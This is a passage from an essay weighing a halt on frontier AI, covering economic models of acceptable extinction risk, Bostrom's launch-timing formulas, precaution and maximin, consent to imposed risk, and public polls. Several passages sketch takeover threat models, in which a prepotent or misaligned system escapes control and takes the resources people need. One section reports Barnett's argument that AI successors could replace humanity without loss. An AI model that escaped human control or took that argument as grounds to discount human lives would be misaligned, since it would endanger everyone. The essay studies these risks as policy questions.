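The first term is the most welfare that people could get if they were infinitely rich, and the second is how much they lose because they are not. Without AI, with 2% growth and a 1% death rate, U is 350 − 25 = 325. An AI that raises growth to 10% would raise U to about 342, so society should accept a risk of up to 4.9%. Even an AI that made everyone infinitely rich overnight would raise U only to 350, which would justify a risk of up to 7.1%, because ordinary growth would already give people most of that welfare.

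Longer life has a much greater effect. If the AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years, U rises to 458 and the cutoff to 29%.

| | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings unlimited consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Jones finds the top row unappealing, and economists often assume that γ is above 1. If γ is 2 or more, no amount of wealth justifies a 10% risk of extinction, but a much longer life might, so the economic case for accepting a large risk depends on medical advances.

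The model compares adopting AI with never adopting it, so it doesn't show that a society facing a 10% risk should go ahead today. Jones notes that it may be best to wait until safety work can lower the risk no further. The model also treats the certain death of a tenth of humanity and a 10% chance that everyone dies as equally bad. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, so the highest risk they accept should be lower than the model's cutoff.

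Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) extends Jones's model to allow for safety progress during a pause and for growth that does not depend on AI. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code for calculating the best length of pause. Correcting it revealed additional cases in which some pausing was best.

A government could also lower the risk by spending money on safety, without halting any research. According to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), Jones has since estimated that it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year to avert catastrophic risk from AI. This is plausible given the value Americans place on their lives. At $10 million a life, removing a one-in-10,000 chance of death is worth $1,000 to each person, slightly more than 1% of American GDP per head.

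Economic growth may itself make societies safer. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which bigger economies are more dangerous, other things equal, but richer societies spend more on protecting themselves. Faster growth can then reduce the overall risk by shortening the period when people can destroy themselves but will not yet pay enough to prevent it. This counts against a halt only if the extra spending comes before the danger. Superintelligence could arrive within a few years, which would leave little time for growth to raise spending on safety.

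### Setting a pace without knowing the risk

In Jones's models the planner knows the risk. Real regulators do not, and newer work considers what they should do while they find out.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showed that society should adopt a technology more slowly when a disaster would do more damage and be hard to reverse, since people can learn about the danger while they wait. *Dark Speculation* (2025) objects that their model needs an estimate of the damage in advance, and asks what happens if a regulator greatly overestimates it.

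In Jones's first model, a regulator with γ = 1 who put the yearly risk at 2% when it was really 1% would give up a 55-fold rise in living standards. With γ = 2, a regulator who made the same mistake would give up a rise of 57%. The opposite mistake is worse, because a regulator with γ = 1 who put the yearly risk at 1% when it was really 2% would run the AI for 40 years and expose humanity to a 55% chance of extinction.

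Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, look for a rule that works even when the regulator knows less than the company it regulates. In their model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology that may turn out good or bad, and it cannot scale back down. People learn about the technology both by scaling it up and by waiting, but scaling up may do irreversible harm and waiting delays the benefits. The company may give too little weight to the harm it does to others, or stand to gain more than its share if the technology turns out well.

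Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result from an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company may scale up in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself, and revises it as evidence comes in. A company will go slower than the cap only if it sees value in waiting for more information, and because the company is less cautious than society, society benefits from the wait too. The adaptive speed limit is the only rule that gives this guarantee and that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

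An adaptive speed limit is a form of pacing while the evidence is good, and it becomes a halt if the evidence is bad enough that the cap stops rising. The theorem therefore supports such a rule, but where a regulator should set the cap today still depends on how likely the regulator thinks it is that the technology is bad.

Gan estimates how much AI companies' customers would lose from slower development. The regulator in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* promises that the monthly risk of losing control will stay under a ceiling and that no advance in capability will arrive more than a year late. To keep both promises, a company first puts all its compute into safety research. It then follows its original development path and gives the remaining compute to safety research. In Gan's scenario, this lowers the chance of losing control from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of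 AI services over five years, and all of it over the first two.

If losing control always meant extinction, a year's delay that cut the risk by 67 percentage points would achieve about ninety times the reduction needed to break even for people now alive. But the scenario starts from a very high risk and assumes that safety research works fairly well. If the research is less than 57% as productive as the AI Futures Project's judgements imply, no policy can fulfil both promises.

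### Bostrom's two answers

Nick Bostrom has written about the cost of delay twice, and the two papers seem to point in opposite directions.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) starts from the number of people the universe could support. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10¹³ stars. If 10 billion people could live around each star, each second of delay in settling the supercluster would forgo more than ten trillion potential lives, which seems an overwhelming reason to move quickly.

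But galaxies last for billions of years, and people can delay technology by only years or decades. A delay wastes only a tiny fraction of the future that would be lost to extinction. If the future lasts a billion years, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth 10 million years of delay. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should make reducing existential risk their first priority.

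That conclusion favours a halt only if the halt lowers the total risk. If overhang made a halt more dangerous than continuing the research, the same enormous numbers would be a reason not to halt.

Other dangers continue while AI is being made safer, so waiting until it is perfectly safe may not be the best choice. Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) models when to launch artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. The best time is when another year of safety work would remove only as much risk as a year of other dangers adds. Suppose those dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, which AGI would end, and safety work removes 5% of the remaining AI risk each year. Once the AI risk has fallen to 2%, another year of work would remove only 0.1 percentage points, so waiting longer gains nothing. Binder was surprised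 at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom considers only the effects on people who are already alive. Critics often compare AI development to Russian roulette, but he prefers to compare it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease, because everyone alive today will die fairly soon without a medical breakthrough.

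People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would live for about 1,400 more. Launching it immediately, with a probability x that it kills everyone, raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% is not a recommendation, because the alternative in that comparison is never to launch superintelligence at all. When people can wait for it to become safer, the wait that maximises their life expectancy is

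t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the risk now, r is the rate at which safety work shrinks it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the result is negative, they should launch at once. Bostrom gives these waits, among others:

| Share of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
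| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Some of these results are sensitive to the assumptions. If the risk is 50% and safety work removes 1% of it a year, people should launch immediately. If they also value each future year 3% less than the one before, they should wait 29 years. But if, even with that discounting, life after the launch would be twice as good as life now, they should launch immediately.

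The waits Bostrom calculates are probably too short because he turns an average of 40 remaining years into a constant death rate of 1/40, or 2.5% a year. The actual rate is about 0.73%, because most people alive are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now. If the risk is 10% and safety work removes a tenth of it each year, launching immediately is best under Bostrom's figures, but using the actual death rate in the same formula gives a wait of about five years.

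The best launch date also varies from person to person. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so Bostrom thinks they should generally prefer an earlier launch, as should a government that gives extra weight to the worst off. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström gives his age as 58, which by this reasoning favours an earlier launch, but he calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

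Bostrom's two papers are compatible. The 2003 paper already noted that someone who cares only about existing people would have to balance the risk of catastrophe against the risk that those people die of old age first. The papers differ in whose lives they count, which greatly changes how much a reduction in risk is worth.

| Whose lives count | Longest delay worth accepting for one percentage point less extinction risk |
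| --- | --- |
| People now alive, with AI preventing nearly all deaths and Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% | 5 months |
| People now alive, with AI preventing all deaths and the actual death rate | 16 months |
| People now alive, with AI preventing a tenth of deaths | 14 years |
| Everyone who could ever live | More than 10 million years |

A person can favour a halt without counting trillions of future lives. If, as in the earlier example, a ten-year halt lowers the risk from 10% to 7.5%, and AI would have prevented every death in those ten years, the halt is worth it to anyone who thinks extinction about three times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive. Roughly 130 million babies are born each year, so counting everyone now alive and everyone born in the next 125 years or so would be enough to reach that threshold.

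One argument against counting future people is that people who are never conceived cannot miss anything. Another is that almost any large decision changes who is conceived, so it leaves few particular people in the distant future better or worse off. In the online discussion of Bostrom's 2026 paper, one critic asked readers to imagine that everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died. Nobody would die early, but the critic was confident that almost any politician would call this a catastrophe.

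The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit objected that even existing people want things that a sum of life-years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and the survival of the world. Bostrom agreed that people want these things. He said that counting only existing people should not be anyone's overall view, though it might be part of a better one.

Evidence on what people want is mixed. A defender of Bostrom's approach cited research by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, whose participants generally did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked plainly. More did when asked to think about the long-term consequences.

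### If AI successors have lives of value

Matthew Barnett, who took part in the 2023 debate on pausing AI, argues that Bostrom's 2003 reasoning does not apply to AI as easily as its supporters assume. An asteroid that killed everyone would end civilisation, but an AI that did so would remain and could settle the galaxies itself. Utilitarians care about well-being or satisfied preferences, whoever has them, so if the AI systems had experiences or preferences that mattered, the future might contain about as much value as it would with humans in charge.

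In that case the billions of years drop out of the calculation, leaving only the loss to people now alive. Barnett considers their deaths a disaster, but some of them would also die while waiting for AI medicine. In one exchange Barnett supposed that a ten-year pause would halve a 2% risk. The pause would save 1% of humanity in expectation, but about 680 million people, more than 8% of the population, would die during it. Barnett concludes that the usual case for delay depends on a preference for the human species as such, which is not a utilitarian premise. Barnett accepts that one could make a utilitarian case by showing that AI successors would not be conscious, or would cause great suffering, but thinks advocates of delay rarely do.

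Critics replied that Barnett was the one making a strong claim. They argued that nobody knows whether AI systems will have experiences, and that calling doubters speciesist is not evidence for the claim. Barnett answered that people should suspend judgement, since an AI civilisation could be better or worse than a human one.

Suspending judgement about whether an AI civilisation would be as valuable as a human one isn't enough to justify leaving the future out of the calculation. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the two would be equally valuable and a 1% chance that the AI civilisation would be worthless. Reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would then still be worth a delay of 100,000 years. Barnett's argument works only if the chance that AI successors would do better than humans almost completely offsets the chance that they would do worse.

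If AI systems killed eight billion people, or let them die, that would suggest they do not care much about the well-being of others. They might still have good lives themselves, but people who hope so need some reason to expect it.

Other critics replied that they value human civilisation and need not apologise for it. Future generations will share people's genes and much of their culture, so they will probably care about many of the same things, while an AI that has killed everyone probably will not. Barnett pointed out that developers train AI on human writing, and that judging the future by human values assumes what is in dispute. This is a fair point against someone who claims to be an impartial utilitarian, but it has no force against most people, who make no such claim.

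### Facts and whose lives count

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Researchers can learn more about how quickly safety work lowers the risk, and about how many deaths only a stronger general system could prevent. If drugs designed with existing models did well in trials over the next few years, a halt would seem to give up less medical benefit. Whether an AI system has experiences is also a question of fact, though there is no agreed test for it.

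Evidence cannot settle whether people who have not been conceived count morally, whether the death of a 20-year-old is worse than that of an 80-year-old, or whether the survival of the human species matters in itself. The right value for Jones's γ depends partly on evidence and partly on moral judgment. Economists can measure how people trade money against their own risk of death, but whether a government should rely on the result when it risks everyone's life is a moral question.

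The answer to the moral question also determines which facts are worth finding out. If only people now alive count, a halt that lowers the risk may still be a mistake, and the number of lives that AI medicine would save can determine whether it is. If all future human lives count fully, that number hardly matters, and the decision depends almost entirely on whether the halt lowers the total risk.

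## Precaution, consent and who may impose the risk

In the break-even sums and growth models, a large enough benefit can justify a risk of extinction. Many supporters of a halt reject this. Some think nobody should rely on such rough estimates when everyone might die. Others think a few companies have no right to impose the risk, however small, because they never asked the people whose lives are at stake. If either group is right, premise 4 is true whatever AI might do for medicine.

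### Weak and strong precaution

Under the precautionary principle, people should guard against a serious danger before they have proof of it. Governments adopted a weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, which states that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. If the same rule applied to AI, a minister could not reject a halt merely because nobody has proved that AI can kill everyone. But the minister would still need a cost-benefit analysis to decide whether a halt was cost-effective.

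The United Nations General Assembly's World Charter for Nature (1982) contains a strong version of the precautionary principle. It says that an activity likely to pose a significant risk to nature should not proceed if people do not fully understand its possible ill effects. The burden of proof falls on whoever wants to go ahead. The *Statement on Superintelligence* places the same burden on developers of superintelligence. Applying this rule to all technologies would be hard to accept, because nobody fully understood the effects of vaccines or railways at first.

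### The least bad worst case

A more exact rule, known as maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In its simplest form, the choice about AI looks like this:

| Option | Best outcome | Worst outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continue | AI ends most disease and ageing | Everyone dies |
| Halt | Medicine improves at its old pace | People go on dying of disease and old age as they do now |

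Someone who follows maximin looks only at the last column and chooses the halt. The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1975 how badly this rule can work. Suppose a person can have a dull, badly paid job in New York or an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago, but must fly to take the Chicago job. A follower of maximin stays in New York because the plane might crash, however unlikely that is.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), defends maximin only for special cases. Gardiner takes three conditions from John Rawls and adds the fourth:

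1. The people deciding have no reliable probabilities.
2. They care little about what they could gain beyond the worst outcome of the cautious option.
3. The other options could end in a way they cannot accept.
4. The outcomes they consider are realistic.

The flight to Chicago fails the first two, because airlines have good accident statistics and the better job matters a lot to the traveller.

With AI, the first condition partly holds. The forecasters whose estimates still differed by a factor of about 170 after long discussion clearly had no reliable probability to agree on. But people can be unsure of a probability and still know something about it, and a minister who is confident that the risk is above 0.1% can already do much of the arithmetic.

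The second condition is the hardest to satisfy. A healthy, well-off 30-year-old might give up the benefits of superintelligence without much regret, but a patient with a year to live could hardly be expected to. The condition is closer to being met if the halt is narrow, because a ban on superintelligence that allows medical AI would deprive patients of less than a ban on all frontier training.

Extinction clearly satisfies the third condition, but people dispute whether it is realistic enough to satisfy the fourth. Silk (2023), in *Should AI Development Be Stopped?*, complained that the warnings were hopelessly vague, and that neither Hinton nor Yudkowsky had explained how the world would get from ChatGPT to the murderous machines of the *Terminator* films. That was a fair criticism of many warnings at the time. Since then, at least one step on the feared route has happened, in the Hugging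 Face incident. The later steps, in which a system outwits everyone and takes the resources people need to live, are still conjecture.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who oversaw the review of federal regulations under President Obama, is more sceptical. In *Maximin* (2020), he calls the rule a terrible idea for regulators in general, but finds it attractive in four situations. In two of them, ordinary cost-benefit analysis would lead to the same choice, because the worst case is either fairly likely or so bad that it outweighs everything else. If Hubinger's 10% is right, AI may well fall into one of these two.

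In Sunstein's third situation, a very bad outcome is more probable than a merely bad one. AI might fit, since a system that had escaped human control would have no obvious reason to stop after killing a tenth of humanity. But some forecasters expect smaller disasters to come first and prompt governments to act. In the fourth, nobody can assign probabilities, which is close to Gardiner's first condition.

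Sunstein warns that in both situations, maximin becomes hard to defend if removing the danger would be very costly or would sacrifice very large gains. Some technologies offer a small or unknown chance of what he calls a miracle, an extremely good outcome such as a cure for ageing. A regulator who can't estimate the chance of either the disaster or the miracle has no more reason to focus on the disaster, unless losing everything is worse than missing the miracle. Most people probably think it is, because survivors can try for the miracle again later, although anyone who dies in the meantime will have missed it.

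### The worst cases of a halt

The table above makes a halt look better than it should by assigning it a mild worst case. Sunstein's best-known objection to strong precaution, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), is that it forbids every option, including doing nothing, because each carries some danger.

A halt could also end in extinction, through an overhang or an engineered disease that advanced AI would have stopped. A government might also go to war to enforce the halt. Silk quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky wants countries to be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and to fear a shooting war less than a broken moratorium.

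*On extinction risk over time and AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, opposes taking such risks but accepts two exceptions, both based on the worst that could happen if research halted. The first is that AI might lower the overall risk of extinction by reducing threats such as nuclear war. The second is that stopping might lead to a fate worse than extinction. The essay's example is a Chinese government that builds AI first and uses it to rule the world permanently, in the manner of Orwell's *1984*.

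If permanent tyranny is worse than death and only a halt could bring it about, maximin requires continuing the research. If halting and continuing can both end with everyone dead, maximin produces a tie. One way to break the tie is to ask which disaster is more likely. One commenter on the essay considers the risk of literal extinction from anything other than AI vanishingly small for the foreseeable future. That is reasonable, but it relies on a judgement about probability, which maximin was supposed to make unnecessary.

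Precaution therefore supports a halt only for someone who already believes premise 3, that a halt would lower the total risk. It adds only a reason to put less weight on the lost benefits, and that reason depends on how much people would miss them.

### Tiny probabilities

A story that Bostrom published in 2009 illustrates Pascal's mugging, the worry that an invented catastrophe could block any activity. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal doubts him, so the mugger offers more. The mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet, however small a probability Pascal assigns to the promise.

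One defence is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring any probability below one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy 56-year-old man would die within a day, a risk such men don't worry about.

Most estimates of the risk from AI are far above Buffon's threshold of 0.01%. The sceptical forecasters' 0.12% is 12 times the threshold, and the surveyed researchers' median of 5% is 500 times it. LeCun's estimate of "below 0.01%" is an exception. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites data from more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38% and 51.4% saw at least a 10% likelihood of outcomes such as a permanent loss of human control. These figures may be wrong, but they are too high to dismiss as a case of Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability matters only because the stakes are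 enormous.

The threshold for ignoring a risk has to apply to the whole course of action, because a risk of any size can be brought below it by dividing the risk into small enough parts, such as years or single training runs. For example, the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% by 2100 is only about 1.6 in 100,000 per year, which Buffon would ignore.

The objection that tiny probabilities should not dictate decisions is stronger against a person or company stopping alone than against a treaty. A worldwide halt might lower the risk of extinction by whole percentage points. If one of several companies stopped and the others carried on, the risk might fall by a thousandth of a point or not at all.

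*On extinction risk over time and AI* also argues that small risks of extinction compound when people take them repeatedly. If people accept a 1% risk whenever the benefits look good, their chance of surviving *n* such gambles is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37% after 100 gambles and under 1% after 500. People who promise to stop later can make the same promise before every gamble, so the essay concludes that they have to stop now.

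The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the chance of survival shrinks towards zero only if the risks stay large enough. If the first gamble carries a 1% risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, people have about a 98% chance of surviving all of them, however many there are. A commenter on the essay argued that a well-aligned AI system might end the draws from the urn. The developers are betting on this, though it is uncertain. The repetition argument still counts against companies that plan to take a similar risk with every new model and have no explanation of when the risk will fall.

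### Gambling with other people's lives

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Fortune (2026) reported that the announcement received more than 150 million views within two days.

Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under but did not accuse them of faking it, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He told Axios that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). Giving up the shares is good evidence that he was sincere, though not that he was right about the risk.

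Hubinger, a senior researcher at the company, publicly agreed with the accusation, which made it harder to dismiss as a critic's exaggeration. The company went on building its product. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found replies like Hubinger's more shocking than the resignation.

The moral claim in Coxon's phrase does not depend on the odds being bad. If a neighbour takes your savings to a casino without asking, you have a complaint even if the bet was good and paid off. On this view, the AI companies wrong everyone they expose to the danger, including people who will benefit.

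Under the Nuremberg Code, which American judges wrote in 1947 after the trial of Nazi doctors, the voluntary consent of human subjects is absolutely essential to an experiment. Subjects must know the risks and be free to leave. The code also prohibits experiments that the researchers have reason to believe will kill or disable someone, "except, perhaps," where the researchers are subjects too. AI developers share the danger they create, but this exception doesn't help them much, because it relaxes the limit on risk without removing the need for consent.

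Medical researchers sometimes cannot get consent, for example from a patient who arrives unconscious after a cardiac arrest. Since 1996, American regulators have allowed some trials on such patients without consent. The condition must be life-threatening, existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and the patients themselves must stand to benefit. The researchers must also consult the community the patients will come from, publish their plans beforehand and submit to an independent monitoring committee. Developers of superintelligence cannot get consent from eight billion people either, so these rules suggest what they might owe people instead, though no AI company has done anything comparable on a world scale.

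The comparison with trial subjects has limits, because researchers act directly on trial subjects, while most people at risk from AI are bystanders, like those who live near a chemical plant. Societies do not normally ask for every bystander's consent.

### When imposing a risk is fair

A right against all imposed risk would make ordinary life impossible. Drivers endanger pedestrians, and aircraft occasionally crash onto people who never consented to flights overhead. If everyone exposed to a risk had to consent to it, one person could block any flight that put them at risk.

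In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson presumes that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but allows exceptions. He considers a risk acceptable if it belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. For example, I may endanger you by driving because you may endanger me in the same way and we are both better off with cars. Each person exposed must benefit, so a large gain to one group can't make up for a loss to another, whereas it can in a cost-benefit analysis.

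Driving and frontier AI look quite different by this test:

| Question | Driving | Frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do the people at risk benefit? | Nearly all use roads or buy goods that travel on them | Perhaps, if the benefits reach them |
| Can they impose a similar risk in return? | Most adults can | Almost nobody can, because only a few companies can train a frontier model |
| Do they have a say? | Voters choose the governments that set speed limits and license drivers | Very little, especially outside the countries where the companies are based |

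A defender of the companies can reply that the first row matters most, since Bostrom calculates that even a risky launch gives nearly everyone a longer life expectancy than never building superintelligence. But the young and healthy probably lose if companies go ahead now rather than wait for a safer AI, and Hansson's test requires the system of risk-taking to work to their advantage too.

The size of the risk also matters. Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year, or 15 in every 100,000. If the sceptical forecasters are right, AI adds 1.6 in 100,000 to each person's yearly chance of death, about a tenth of the risk from traffic. Hubinger's figure, about 1% a year, is nearly 70 times the risk from traffic. But comparing individual risks ignores the fact that extinction would kill everyone at once and leave nobody to compensate.

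Hansson's answer allows for superintelligence, but developers would need to share the benefits more widely and give the people exposed to the risk a real say in whether and when to proceed. Until they do, a halt would be one way to stop them from imposing the risk unfairly.

### Patients who did not agree to wait

People whom AI would cure have not consented to a delay. The Times of Israel reported that when Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, he wrote that "not building the technology deprives humanity of benefits" or leaves it to authoritarian powers. A 70-year-old with heart disease could complain that people who impose a halt are gambling with her life, as Coxon said the companies gamble with his.

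One reply is that withholding help differs from doing harm. A company that builds a dangerous system puts people at risk, while one that stops building only fails to help them. The argument works fairly well for a company that stops voluntarily, since nobody has a general right to make others invent a cure. It works less well for a ban, because the government then actively prevents willing researchers from helping willing patients.

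Another reply is that patients may accept risks for themselves but not for others. Since 2018, American law has let some people with life-threatening illnesses take drugs that have passed only the earliest human trials, without the regulator's permission. A patient who takes such a drug chooses to risk their own life, but building superintelligence quickly in the hope of a cure might kill everyone else as well.

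That answers the claim that patients have a right to have the AI built, but under a halt they still lose something, possibly their lives, through a decision they did not make. If nobody may impose a risk of death without consent, continuing and halting are both wrong, much as strong precaution would rule out both as too dangerous. People therefore have to find a fair way to decide between them.

### What the public says

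Polls are the easiest way to find out what people would accept, and most of the recent ones are American. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes an AP-NORC poll in which majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) called the pace too quick. Coxon's resignation in the month of the poll doesn't seem to have caused this view, because 63% of Americans already held it in February, according to the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).

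Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) gives the exact wording of a September question from Quinnipiac University about extinction. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the full answers, along with a question about what companies should do. The main poll on prohibition was released with the *Statement on Superintelligence* by a group that campaigns for a ban. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) has the poll's details, and Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* breaks down its headline figure of 64%.

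| Poll | US sample and date | Question | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AP-NORC, from Labow | 2,140 adults, 24–28 September 2026 | Is AI developing too fast, too slow or at about the right pace? (paraphrased) | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Adults, released 30 September 2026 | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so concerned, 11% not at all |
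| Quinnipiac University Poll | The same | Which of four options is closest to what US AI companies should do? (paraphrased) | 30% stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 adults, 29 September–5 October 2025 | Should anyone develop superhuman AI, and if so when? (paraphrased) | 30% never, 34% only once it is shown to be safe and controllable |

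The 73% who are concerned about human survival do not all expect extinction. The phrase "could potentially" covers even small chances, so someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand may well be somewhat concerned. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled between 29 May and 3 June 2026 called human extinction because of AI likely.

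Support for stopping depends heavily on the alternatives offered. Only 30% chose to stop in the Quinnipiac poll, where people could choose to slow down instead. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September 2026, also found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, however, 64% wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe. That result is consistent with the other two if people want most AI to advance more slowly and superintelligence to wait. In a September poll by Data for Progress, reported by Common Dreams, more than two-thirds of over 1,300 likely voters backed the Sanders and Casar proposal, which would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a regulator had set rules.

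### Why a poll is not consent

People can consent only for themselves, so if 64% of the patients on a ward agree to join a trial, the doctors may not enrol the other 36%. Consent also has to be informed, and a respondent who has just read a short definition of superhuman AI knows much less about it than a trial subject should know about a drug. In Jain's poll, 25% of voters thought AI could end humanity but did not rank it among their two most important issues. They may feel helpless, or they may not have thought much about the answer. Researchers must also let a trial subject withdraw, but nobody has to act on the results of a poll.

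The American polls also leave out most of the people at risk, since the United States has about 4% of the world's population. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more adults feel positive than negative about AI in 34 of the 37 countries in a Gallup survey. This is a reason not to assume that the rest of the world shares American worries, although people can feel positive about AI without accepting a risk of extinction.

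If polls that favour restriction do not count as consent to a halt, the companies have even weaker evidence of consent to the risk. Widespread use of their products does not show consent, because someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has not agreed to the building of superintelligence.

When a danger affects too many people to ask each of them for consent, countries usually let legislatures and regulators decide. The public seems to want something similar for AI. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), respondents most often wanted international scientific organisations to determine how advanced AI develops, with national regulators close behind and technology companies fourth. But a national legislature represents only its own citizens. If the US Congress voted to allow superintelligence, the 96% of humanity living elsewhere would bear the same risk without having had a vote,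 and if it voted for a ban, they would lose whatever benefits American companies would have brought them.

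## Why papers by AI researchers often do not propose a halt

Many AI research papers treat human extinction as a serious possibility, but very few propose to stop the work. Legislators voting on a halt cannot infer from this that the experts have considered one and rejected it, because many researchers who favour a halt have reasons not to say so in such papers.

Authors give some of these reasons themselves, and other people attribute the rest to them. An outsider's guess about why an author didn't propose a halt is weaker evidence than the author's own account.

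### A halt in Critch and Krueger's paper

Critch and Krueger's 2020 paper is a good test case because they take the danger so seriously. They expected a prepotent system, meaning one that transforms the world and that nobody can stop, to make the Earth unlivable unless people worked hard to prevent it. They called developing the necessary abilities "a considerable and highly objectionable risk". They then noted that people could all agree never to create such a system, but said this was "not an answer to the question at hand".

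Their question was how likely humanity would be to die out if somebody did deploy a prepotent system. Let D mean that somebody deploys one and E that it causes human extinction. Then

P(E) = P(E|D) × P(D)

Critch and Krueger's question concerns P(E|D), the probability of extinction if the system is built. An agreement never to build it would lower P(D), the probability that it is built, without changing P(E|D), so they were right that such an agreement didn't answer their question. But this is not an argument against a halt, because lowering either probability lowers the risk. If P(D) is 40% and P(E|D) is 50%, the risk is 20%, and halving either probability reduces it to 10%.

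A little later they came back to the idea and wondered whether people could ever run a prepotent system as safely as the best organisations run air traffic control. They thought that trying would seem an unnecessary risk from many perspectives, and asked "why not build highly beneficial non-prepotent AI instead?" They left the question open.

Critch and Krueger don't explain why they didn't take the idea of stopping the research further. They list four debates they deliberately left out, such as what counts as a human being, but whether to stop the research isn't among them. They say they wrote for AI researchers who already had some interest in preventing extinction and wanted to know how to start on the technical problems. They were not trying to show that extinction is likely, or that preventing it should come before everything else. Most of the paper describes 29 directions for research,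 each with a note on how the work could do harm.

Critch and Krueger wrote in those notes that leaving out every research direction with possible bad side effects would have produced "a very empty document". One such direction is a theory of how well people and machines can reason with limited computing power. It would make machine-learning research more efficient, and they couldn't tell whether that would raise or lower the risk of extinction. Another is software that infers what people believe, which might become prepotent by absorbing the knowledge on the internet. They included both and asked researchers to be careful, but conceded that some approaches might have to be "cut short".

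Critch and Krueger also thought that other people might decide on a halt later. Researchers who study how powerful AI systems treat one another might find that nobody can make their interactions safe, and could then "advise strongly" for building at most one very powerful system, or none. Critch and Krueger wanted society to sort computing work into four groups: obviously safe, safe with the developer's own precautions, in need of an outside regulator, and work that "should not be permitted under any conditions". Their example of the last group was developing a misaligned prepotent system. They declined to take sides in the general debate between regulation and innovation.

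A ban on that work would have to cover much more than their example suggests. In two of the paper's main routes to extinction, the developers fail to recognise that their system is prepotent, or that it is misaligned. A rule against misaligned prepotent systems wouldn't stop them, because they would think they were obeying it. To work, the rule would have to forbid any system that might be prepotent until somebody had shown it to be safe, which is a conditional halt. Critch and Krueger did not draw that conclusion, but it follows from their account of how these failures happen.

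### Krueger six years later

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for slower progress, Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal, asked for "an immediate, indefinite international moratorium on frontier AI development" (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Human extinction 'just a matter of time'*). He welcomed the calls to slow down but thought the plans did not go far enough or fast enough.

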